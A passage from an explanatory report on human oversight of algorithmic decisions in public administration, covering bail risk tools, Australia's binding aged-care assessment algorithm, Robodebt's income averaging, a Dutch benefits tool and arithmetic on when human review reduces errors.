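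### Bail judges who did worse than the tool

The evidence from bail decisions is much less favorable to human judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A tool rated each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest on scales of 1 to 6, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

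Frequent overrides do not show whether the person or the model was right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge in a Wisconsin bail experiment departed from the model's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by making a more lenient decision. The judge may have predicted outcomes better than the model, or may simply have preferred leniency.

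Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened had the city released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Their measure is

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. A judge who is lenient but ranks defendants exactly as the tool does has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

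The average Δ was 2.4 percentage points, an increase in misconduct of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The other 10% beat the tool on accuracy, and Angelova and colleagues report in the published version that these judges also beat it on fairness. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so these results were not just luck.

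The better judges did not differ from the others in experience, party affiliation or how often they overrode the algorithm, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to events, detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, treats the evidence about what makes a good judge as suggestive because it covers only 62 judges.

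### Why the two settings may differ

The two studies made different comparisons. The trial's most secure finding is that teams did better with a score than without one. Angelova and colleagues compared the tool alone with judges who already had it, and did not estimate how those judges would have done without it. Both results could hold in a single office if staff decided better with a model than without one, but the model alone would have done better still. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 laboratory experiment with this pattern, in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm.

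Caseworkers can also reasonably be expected to add more than bail judges. The screening teams had heard an allegation that the tool did not use. The judges generally decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The report did contain some facts the tool ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but most judges seem to have used them badly.

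Bail judges also had a narrower goal than child protection teams, since the law let them consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, which the tool was built to predict. Judges with little extra information would probably not regularly beat a statistical tool at predicting that risk. Child protection teams have to consider the risk, what the law permits and what a visit could achieve.

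The output also differed. The judges saw a recommendation, while the Colorado teams saw only a number and had to reach a unanimous decision. Albright found that a recommendation can change decisions independently of the prediction behind it. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, but the trial did not randomize team size. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

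### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Angelova and colleagues needed this information about people the tool would have released but a judge detained, to know how the tool would have done. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, since the detained defendants might all have behaved well, all have offended, or fallen somewhere in between.

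One solution is to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants who look similar in the data. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that this can be badly biased, because the judge may have detained someone for a reason the data don't include. Angelova and colleagues instead used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random within a shift. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, extended the line to 100%, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the city had released everybody.

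An overall rate of 14.7% would oddly mean that the judges had detained safer people than they released. The city released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested, so only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done so if released. This arithmetic is rough, and the margin of error allows a rate of about 20% among the detained, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the extended line. But at least 87% of judges still do worse than the tool in a version that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or worst about the remaining defendants.

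The problem is milder in child protection, because hospitals record injuries whether or not an agency has investigated. But researchers still see how each child fares only under the decision that was made. Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, so they could compare groups without knowing what would have happened to any particular child under the other decision.

### Stand-in targets

A model often predicts something easy to find in the records instead of what the agency cares about. The child protection tools predict removal from home because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files. But officials decide which children to remove. If they have been too quick to remove children from poor families, the model will rate similar families as high-risk, and its predictions will look accurate as long as officials keep doing this.

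The stand-in had some value in Colorado, since children with higher scores later had worse hospital records. But the teams reduced harm without following the score, so something besides accuracy at predicting removals must have mattered.

In bail, the prediction is closer to the legal goal but still doesn't match it. An arrest is not proof of a crime, and a measure of any misconduct counts a missed hearing the same as a violent attack. To test whether the weaker judges had scored poorly because they focused on preventing serious crimes, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. With this weighting, 91% of the judges still did worse than the tool.

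### High risk and high benefit

Suppose a visit would lower one family's risk of a serious incident from 40% to 38% and another family's from 15% to 5%. An accurate risk model ranks the first family higher, but an agency with time for only one visit would prevent more harm by visiting the second. In the Colorado trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated within the previous year, and another visit may have added little.

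*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that agencies should evaluate a model as a change of policy, by its effect on decisions and people's lives. One of its examples is Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils likely to drop out of school. One study found that the system had little or no effect on the pupils' success. Predicting which intervention will help each person does not guarantee success either. In another of the paper's examples, a pilot showed caseworkers which employment programme was predicted to help each jobseeker most, and the caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

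Benefit is also much harder to predict than risk, because nobody observes the same person both with and without help. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by expected benefit. They used data from five randomised trials, including cash grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States and smaller school classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk benefited somewhat more on average, but with a great deal of unexplained variation. Choosing by expected benefit was clearly better when the model could estimate benefits accurately, but Sharma and Wilder had to give it part of the outcomes in advance to make it that accurate. Most of the trials had too little information for a real model to match this accuracy, so an agency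 that ranks by risk may be doing the best it can with poor data.

Caseworkers sometimes override a ranking because they think someone lower down would benefit more. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat such overrides as limited, as when a homelessness service has few places in transitional housing. In their theory, a caseworker should override only if the gain exceeds the expected value of saving that override for a later household. If she has one override and two households still to come, she should use it on the first only if the gain is at least what she expects from the second.

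Pokharel and colleagues compared this theory with records from St. Louis for 2008–2014. When the usual pattern pointed to transitional housing, each additional departure from transitional housing in the previous week was associated with about 5% lower odds that a caseworker would send the household to a shelter instead. They had to infer the usual pattern from past placements, and they acknowledge that other explanations based on scarcity fit equally well. Still, the result suggests that an override may reflect whether a room was free rather than a disagreement about risk.

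### A rule for dividing the cases

An office can divide its cases between people and a model. Grimon and Mills leave open how best to do this with child protection reports, but the logic is easier to see with a benefit application, where the applicant is either eligible or not before anyone decides.

Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is ineligible, and suppose that a wrongful refusal costs 9 units and a wrongful grant costs 1. These numbers are invented. If the office grants the application, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × 1. If it refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of 9 × (1 − *p*). Refusal is cheaper when

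9 × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > 0.9.

If the office can only pay or refuse, it should pay applicants who are 85% likely to be ineligible, because wrongly refusing the 15% who are eligible would do more harm than paying the 85% who are not.

Now suppose the office can refer the case to a caseworker, with an expected loss of 0.3 that covers her time and her expected mistakes. Granting automatically has a lower expected loss than referral when *p* is below 0.3. Refusing automatically has a lower expected loss than referral when 9 × (1 − *p*) is below 0.3, which means *p* is above about 0.967. The office should refer every case in between.

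| Chance of ineligibility (*p*) | Cost of granting | Cost of refusing | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.30 | Grant |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.30 | Refer |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Refuse |

The range of probabilities for automatic grants is nine times as wide as the range for automatic refusals, because the loss from a wrongful refusal is nine times the loss from a wrongful grant. More generally, if the losses from a wrongful refusal, a wrongful grant and a referral are *a*, *b* and *h*, the office should grant when the probability that a grant would be wrongful is below *h*/*b* and refuse when it is above 1 − *h*/*a*. Referral is worthwhile for some cases only if *h* is less than *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.9 here.

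The rule does not carry over directly to child protection, where a high chance of harm is not enough to justify an investigation. The agency would need to estimate the harm with an investigation and without one.

### When the probabilities or the costs are wrong

The rule works only if *p* is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that 97% of applicants with a *p* of 0.97 are ineligible. Suppose the true share is 90%. Among 1,000 such applicants, the office expects to refuse 30 eligible people but refuses 100. The cost is 900 units instead of 270, and referring them all would have cost 300. An error at low values of *p* does less damage. If the model gives a *p* of 0.2 but 40% of those applicants are ineligible, granting costs only 0.1 units more per case than referral.

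A model's estimate can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose 100 of those 1,000 applicants have irregular incomes, and only 85% of them are ineligible, compared with about 98.3% of the other 900. The average is still 97%, but 15 of the 30 wrongful refusals now fall on the 100 applicants with irregular incomes. For this group, the average loss from an automatic refusal is 1.35 per case, more than four times the loss from referral.

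The office may never notice a wrongful refusal, because if the applicant does not appeal, the case looks the same in the records as a correct refusal. To find these errors, the office would have to give a random sample of cases to caseworkers who do not know what the model decided, as it would to find errors at the bottom of a ranked queue.

An audit cannot determine what the costs should be. If a wrongful refusal costs 30 instead of 9, the threshold for automatic refusal rises from 0.967 to 0.99. If it costs 3, the threshold falls to 0.9. Anyone who thinks no saving could justify wrongly refusing a person rent money is in effect setting the cost at infinity, and the office should then never refuse automatically. The model and its predictions are the same in every case, and who may set the costs is a moral question.

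The number of mistakes that referral causes is also uncertain, because it depends on who receives the case. A caseworker who can phone the applicant and clear up a missing payslip may make few mistakes, but one who resembles the weaker bail judges may make more than the model. Angelova and colleagues therefore conclude that no single policy on human oversight will be right everywhere. What the caseworker sees may also matter. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) analyse recommendations by how often people comply with them and what people would decide without them, which could help an office decide when to refer a case without showing the model's recommendation.

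Each referral can also cost more as the office refers more cases. In the example, the cost of 0.3 per case could consist of 0.1 for the caseworker's time and 0.2 for her mistakes. If her caseload then doubles and she makes more mistakes because she is rushed, the cost of mistakes could rise to 0.9 and the total to 1.0, at which point referral is not worthwhile for any case. Under the formula, the office should then decide every case automatically, although hiring a second caseworker might be cheaper.

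## What happens when officials cannot override the output

Before an office can let software decide cases, or require caseworkers to sign results they cannot change, someone has to set rules for the questions caseworkers would otherwise judge individually. Suppose students who live away from home get a larger grant, and one student sleeps at her parents' house three nights a week. A caseworker could ask her a few questions and decide whether she qualifies, but a programmer has to choose one test for every student, such as the address in the population register.

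### From caseworkers to designers

The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to people like this programmer. They studied the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, and distinguished three kinds of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, the kind Lipsky wrote about, an official meets the applicant and weighs the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters answers into a program that limits the possible decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles an ordinary case. A camera photographs a speeding car, software looks up the owner and sends the fine, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

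Bovens and Zouridis accepted that such systems apply the law very consistently, but they worried about who controls the designers. A statute is seldom precise enough to run as code, so the designers fill the gaps when they translate it. Each of these choices works like a small piece of legislation, but parliament doesn't vote on it, and a court may only see it if somebody contests a fine. They also asked how a system without caseworkers could deal fairly with difficult cases.

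*Automated Discretion* (2020), written with the legal scholar Marlies van Eck, returned to the argument when some agencies were using models that learn from data and many were passing data to one another automatically. Van Eck's doctoral research had examined chains in which one Dutch agency's decision becomes another's input, so an error in a person's recorded income can reduce a benefit somewhere else. The designers who hold discretion therefore include data specialists and staff of other organisations, and the official who answers the phone may not know where the error came from.

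A designer's discretion differs from a caseworker's, so it is slightly misleading to say that discretion "moves" from one to the other. A caseworker decides about one applicant at a time and can think again with the next, whereas a designer decides once for everybody, before anyone has applied. The designer's mistakes therefore reach far more people, but they are also easier to find and correct because they affect everyone in the same situation. Front-office staff also keep some discretion, because someone still has to enter a description of the applicant into the computer, as Trelleborg's caseworkers did through their activity plans.

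### How answers become a funding level in Australian aged care

Australia's home care programme, Support at Home, started on 1 November 2025. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, worth roughly 11,000 to 78,000 Australian dollars a year. The Integrated Assessment Tool, a long questionnaire scored by an algorithm, determines which level an older person gets.

An assessor visits or phones the person, which can take up to three hours in a complex case. She can record the answers in an online portal, in an app or on paper, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). She also uses whichever of 11 clinical tests apply, such as those for memory or mobility. The algorithm then works in three layers, which officials describe in the papers released with the department's *Dot points on override* (2026). It considers what the person can do,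 how well their current help meets their remaining needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar scores. The result is one of the eight levels, a place in a more basic programme, or no ongoing support.

A second caseworker, the assessment delegate, then makes the legal decision. She has formal authority over the level, but she can approve only the level the algorithm produced. The output is therefore binding, and the algorithm has complete effective authority over the level once the answers are entered.

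Suppose an assessor visits Joan, who is 84 and cannot get out of bed alone. Her husband lifts her every morning, so the assessor records that Joan has help getting up. The algorithm puts her at level 3. The assessor thinks Joan needs level 5, because her husband has a bad heart and cannot go on lifting her for long. The assessor can write this in a comment box, but the algorithm does not use the comments. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the comments help the assessor write a support plan, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That plan still has to fit the level 3 budget.

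At the same hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, answered that the delegate is "a point of check and balance" who confirms that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On this account, officials make sure the algorithm runs on an accurate description of the person, which is a much narrower task than deciding how much care that person needs.

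HelloCare (2025) reports that the department calls the tool rule-based and says it is not artificial intelligence. That description is nearly right. Officials wrote the first two layers into the Aged Care Rules 2025, but the third consists of regression equations, which are not in the Rules. Regression is a statistical method for working out how much weight to give each factor, and it is much older than modern machine learning. Once set, the weights work like any other rule until officials change them.

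### Why assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the algorithm in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people. According to HelloCare, the department's guidance of May 2025 still let them accept or adjust the result. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual that allowed overrides only to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care. In the covering message, the department told assessors not to use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

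The override button stayed in the software. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor who used it and to raise any misuse with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach". In its prepared answers, the department also ruled out an override for First Nations people and recommended culturally appropriate tests instead.

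These papers give a legal reason. Section 81-10 of the Rules sets out the criteria for each level, and the department reads it as not allowing a different ongoing classification. That explains why officials withdrew their earlier guidance, but not why the government wanted such strict rules. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate that the government had decided to remove the override, a decision dated at the hearing to the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. If that date is right, the May 2025 guidance offered assessors a power the government had decided to remove about a year earlier.

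Pugh defended the change on grounds of equal treatment. Under the old system, he said, people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20–25% of packages were approved at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. Differences between local populations might explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. He also took the $4 billion left unspent in people's packages as a sign that some people had been given too much. That is weaker evidence, since people also leave money unspent when they cannot find a provider.

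The department's other defence is that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed those data, thought it prudent to run a classification system for a while without letting it determine funding, much like shadow mode. It stated that it had not examined whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Some of the clinical tests were also rarely used in the trial, and fewer than 3% of participants had taken the depression test or either of the incontinence tests. The trial could not show what would happen to people once nobody could correct the result.

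### Reviews, complaints and criticism

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 such requests in about the first seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate was therefore about ten times higher than before. Publicity and the programme's novelty may explain some of the increase.

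By early June 2026 the department had finished 606 of the reviews. It upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, which is 59% of the two combined. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% is a poor guide to decisions in general, because people who ask for a review tend to have a reason. Probably fewer than 1% of all assessments led to a request, given that assessors completed more than 200,000 in 2024–25, but this is an equally poor guide, because someone who is frail may accept a wrong level without asking for a review. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same Rules, so many of the changes may have come from corrected answers.

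The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its main finding as unreasonable administration. The Ombudsman criticised the department for not explaining how answers lead to results, and said the tool was a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, one of the department's officials had written that the tool was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because regression equations are easy to check but only for people who have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

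The investigation did not test whether the levels were clinically right or how often they were wrong. Experts writing in Aged Care Insite note that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or what happens to those people. They also argue that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines the results. This may not always happen, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but a small error near the boundary between two levels can move someone a whole level.

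In the *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the aged care system, accepts that the government meant the tool to make assessments consistent. But she thinks many features of the programme, including long waits and co-payments, also ration care and limit federal spending. She objects that older people have to challenge algorithmic decisions that do not reflect their needs, and that the burden of complaining falls on those least able to bear it. She also points to a gap in the Aged Care Act, whose statement of rights puts obligations on care providers but not on the government that sets the rules.

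### Correcting an answer and changing a result

In 2026 the government made several changes that appear to restore the override. Previously, an assessment was locked once the assessor finalised it. From 29 June, delegates could send a finalised assessment back for amendment and compare the new result with the old one, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

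This helps if the assessor made a mistake, such as recording that Joan could get out of bed by herself. She could now correct the answer, and the level might rise. But in the example every answer was true, and the assessor objected to the level the algorithm assigned based on them. An override would let her or the delegate approve level 5 without changing the answers. Kathy Eagar, a professor and one of the tool's best-known critics, called the new function a workaround and "not really a fix".

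Removing the power to override could also tempt assessors to misreport. An assessor who is sure that Joan needs level 5 might record her husband's help as inadequate to see whether the level goes up. The assessor would then be exercising discretion in a way that nobody could supervise. Joan might get the care she needs, but based on a doubtful record, while the clients of a more scrupulous assessor get less.

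The government also added a way to escalate complex cases where the funding seems not to match a person's needs. According to Liao, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision if the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to the escalation process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the algorithms, with a report due in the first half of that year.

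Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. Assessors still could not replace a level set by the algorithm when the Ombudsman reported in late October.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

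Several critics have compared the aged care tool with Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's welfare agency used from 2016 to find and recover overpaid benefits. The scheme's central calculation was a division simple enough to do by hand.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The agency's software compared these figures with the earnings people had reported, and asked them to explain any discrepancy. If somebody didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

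Take an invented case. Sam earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and lives on a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. He truthfully reports that he is earning nothing. His employer's return shows $13,000 for the year, without saying when he stopped working. The average is

$13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 a fortnight.

Suppose that the benefit falls by half of any earnings above $150. The software then treats Sam as overpaid in each fortnight on benefit by

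($500 − $150) ÷ 2 = $175,

and over 13 fortnights this comes to $2,275. He owes nothing, because he earned nothing while he was on benefit.

If Alex had worked the same 13 fortnights at the same wage but claimed the benefit during them and hidden the earnings, the overpayment would have been ($1,000 − $150) ÷ 2 = $425 each fortnight.

| | Sam, who worked before claiming | Alex, who worked while claiming |
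| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings for the year | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Average per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Debt by averaging | $2,275 | $2,275 |
| True debt | $0 | $5,525 |

Averaging income is reliable for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing. The method cannot distinguish between these two situations and produces wrong results for both.

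Welfare staff had used averaging before, but they had also asked employers for pay records to check discrepancies. Robodebt left that work to the people who received the letters. The agency went from about 20,000 such interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Some frontline staff could see that the debts were wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017, but the scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully raised about $1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly $750 million of this and had to pay it back.

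The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Lawyers in the responsible department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention the problem. A tribunal later ruled against debts of this kind in individual cases. The government did not appeal to a court and kept using the method for everyone else. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The scheme was meant to save money, but by the Commission's figures it cost about $565 million more than it brought in.

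Averaging was much simpler than the models in the university admissions study, which hardly affected who got in. It could turn a debt of zero into one of thousands of dollars because the agency treated the result as correct whenever a person failed to prove otherwise.

Robodebt differed from the aged care system in that it was unlawful and estimated people's past income from a yearly total. The aged care Rules are law, and an assessor talks to the person. But in both systems, a caseworker can recognise a wrong result and is unable to change it. The Royal Commission had recommended first that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language and access to the underlying rules, and second that a body should monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman found that the aged care department had followed neither recommendation.

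### What binding rules offer

Under a binding rule, two people with the same recorded answers get the same level, whether they live in Sydney or a remote town. That matters a good deal if assessors in one region used to approve the top level more than twice as often as those in another. But the rule doesn't make the recorded answers consistent. Assessors carry out about 24% of assessments by phone, and an assessor who watches Joan try to stand up may record something different from one who asks her by phone how she manages. The tool may have moved some of the old inequality from the decision to the recorded answers, where it is harder to see.

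The gain in speed depends on how much of the work the software replaces. Trelleborg's robot handles some applications from start to finish, and Robodebt greatly increased the number of debt letters. In aged care, the slow part is the assessment. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for one in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Forbidding overrides can save only the time a delegate would have spent reconsidering the assigned level.

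Budget control is the strongest argument for the government's position. Assessors meet the people who need support but don't have to find the money for it, so if they could override the algorithm without limit, they could gradually raise funding levels until the programme has to make others wait longer. A binding algorithm lets the government predict and adjust spending. If 100,000 people receive funding and officials redraw one boundary so that 5% of them move to a level that pays $8,000 less a year, annual spending falls by $40 million.

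When assessors cannot override the output, much of the discretion passes to whoever sets the boundaries between levels of care. No assessor has to refuse anyone, and a person moved to a lower level may think the change reflects her health rather than a limit on spending. Governments are entitled to limit what they spend on care, but they could do it more openly by assessing how much help people need and then stating what share of that help the budget will cover.

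Even with a fixed budget, the department could let delegates depart from the algorithm in a limited share of cases, much as in the theory of Pokharel and colleagues, and require written reasons. These reasons would also show officials where the rules fit badly. At the Senate hearing, the department could not say how often delegates had challenged a result. If assessors had been able to override the algorithm for people with motor neurone disease, who can deteriorate within weeks, officials might soon have noticed the pattern. As it was, the government announced a priority pathway for them on 3 June 2026, seven months after the programme began.

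## How far human review and appeals correct a model's errors

If Australia's aged care delegates regain their power to override, they will still have to notice that a funding level is wrong before they can correct it. Many laws and guidelines depend on a person to notice a model's mistakes.

### Policies that require human oversight

The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concludes from the research that people generally cannot oversee a model effectively, although such policies assume they can.

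He also argues that these policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. When critics point out that a model makes mistakes, the agency can answer that an official takes the final decision, and adopt the model without fixing it. If the model then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, even if she had little chance of spotting the mistake.

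Green therefore wants agencies to show, before they adopt a model, that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and agencies could go ahead only with approval.

The wider evidence is more mixed than Green's first conclusion suggests. The chatbot's wrong suggestions misled the Los Angeles caseworkers, and most of the bail judges did worse than their tool. But a tenth of the judges beat it, and Allegheny County's screeners often resisted miscalculated scores. The Colorado trial suggests that people and a model can work well together, though it did not test whether teams could catch the model's errors. People's ability to oversee a model evidently varies widely between offices. This weakens Green's general pessimism but strengthens his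 case for demanding evidence from each agency.

His proposal also has difficulties. Running a model in shadow mode shows how often it is wrong, but not how officials will react to its output, so an agency would also have to test its reviewers, for instance on old cases with known answers. Public approval is less useful when the people giving it lack important information. The cabinet that considered Robodebt, for example, did not hear about the legal advice against it. Agencies also rarely have to prove that caseworkers decide well without a model. If they need evidence only to adopt a new procedure, they may keep an old one that produces more mistakes.

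### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the power, information, time and competence to change the result. The reviewer's information has to be at least partly independent of the model's. If a benefits model rejects a man's claim because an outdated record lists him as employed, a reviewer who checks only that record will reject it too. To find the error, she needs to see his dismissal letter or speak to him.

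Correcting a model's errors takes time. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). A reviewer with three minutes per file can check that the form is complete, but she can't phone an employer and wait for an answer.

Ensuring that reviewers are competent is harder than it sounds. They have to know the rules and have some idea of how the model goes wrong. The Colorado caseworker, for example, wrongly thought the score included a drink-driving charge. The better bail judges were no more experienced than the others, so an agency has to measure how well its reviewers do instead of relying on seniority.

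A reviewer also needs the power to change the result, which the aged care delegates lacked, and must not be penalized for using it. Even a small penalty can discourage disagreement. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of reasons that a supervisor will read, a tired caseworker has a good reason to agree. Written reasons are still useful because they show where the model fits badly. The agency could also ask for them in a random sample of agreements, so that agreeing is not always easier.

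### A Dutch benefits tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city, under a fictitious name, where several of these conditions are in doubt. The city publishes a register of its algorithms, which lists 18 systems in use. One of them, Avola, helps caseworkers assess whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. It applies legal rules that people have turned into software, and legal experts check the result. In the register, the city classes Avola as high-risk and stresses that it decides nothing automatically, because a caseworker has the final say.

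De Troya and colleagues interviewed city staff and held workshops with staff, ombudsman officials and civil society organisations. They then used a method from safety engineering to work out how the safeguards around Avola could fail. The method starts from a loss, such as a wrongful refusal, and traces which missing or mistaken actions would allow it.

In one scenario, the software Avola applies every rule correctly but wrongly recommends refusing a benefit because the city's data about the applicant are out of date. The caseworker could correct the error but doesn't, and the applicant loses the benefit. The caseworker may trust Avola because it seems simply to apply the law, which is an example of automation bias. She may also be short of time, and if she departs from the recommendation, she may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff check.

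The applicant can complain, but a city employee told the researchers that complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. She may review it carefully, but she is reviewing her own decision. The city may also handle each complaint separately. If ten people complain about the same outdated database, ten caseworkers could each correct one file without anyone asking the developer to fix the fault.

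The city's fundamental rights assessment of Avola contains no error rate. When asked how it measured errors, the city wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. An agency cannot know that its errors are marginal unless it counts them. The assessment also mentions "legal tests" before the software goes into use but does not describe them, which would make it hard for an ombudsman to check how the city translated the law into software. The public register records only that the city carried out the assessment.

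These failures are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and the city cooperated by giving them documents that the public could not see. Only eight people took part, none of them a caseworker who uses Avola or a person whose benefits depend on it, so the study cannot show how often caseworkers accept wrong recommendations. It does show that the city could not tell how often this happens, and so had little evidence for its assurance about the caseworker's final say.

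### When review barely reduces the errors

The error rate matters because a reviewer can make mistakes too. Take an invented office where a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the wrong ones, but she also reverses 19 of the 950 correct ones. The number of errors left is

50 − 20 + 19 = 49.

The office has paid for 1,000 reviews and removed one error. An outsider couldn't tell this from the rate at which the reviewer disagreed with the model. She disagreed 39 times, and the rate would be the same if all 39 reversals had been right, which would have left only 11 errors.

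To see what would help, let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct ones that she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

50 × *c* > 950 × *w*, which means *c* > 19 × *w*.

The reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. In the example, she reverses 40% of wrong recommendations and 2% of correct ones, a ratio of 20, which is just above the threshold.

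| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct recommendations reversed | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 50 |
| As in the example | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Told to be more suspicious | 30 | 57 | 77 |
| Better at spotting errors | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Better at spotting errors and at leaving correct results alone | 40 | 5 | 15 |

The suspicious reviewer catches more errors than the reviewer in the example but leaves the office worse off than if she had approved all the model's decisions. The reviewer in the last row probably has better information, such as a recent payslip, which helps her recognise wrong refusals and leave correct ones alone.

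The better the model, the more accurate a reviewer must be to improve on it. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer from the example would correct 4 and wrongly reverse about 20, raising the number of errors from 10 to 26. With a poor model that makes 200 errors, she would reduce the number to 136. An office that improves its model therefore has to check whether its old review procedure still reduces errors.

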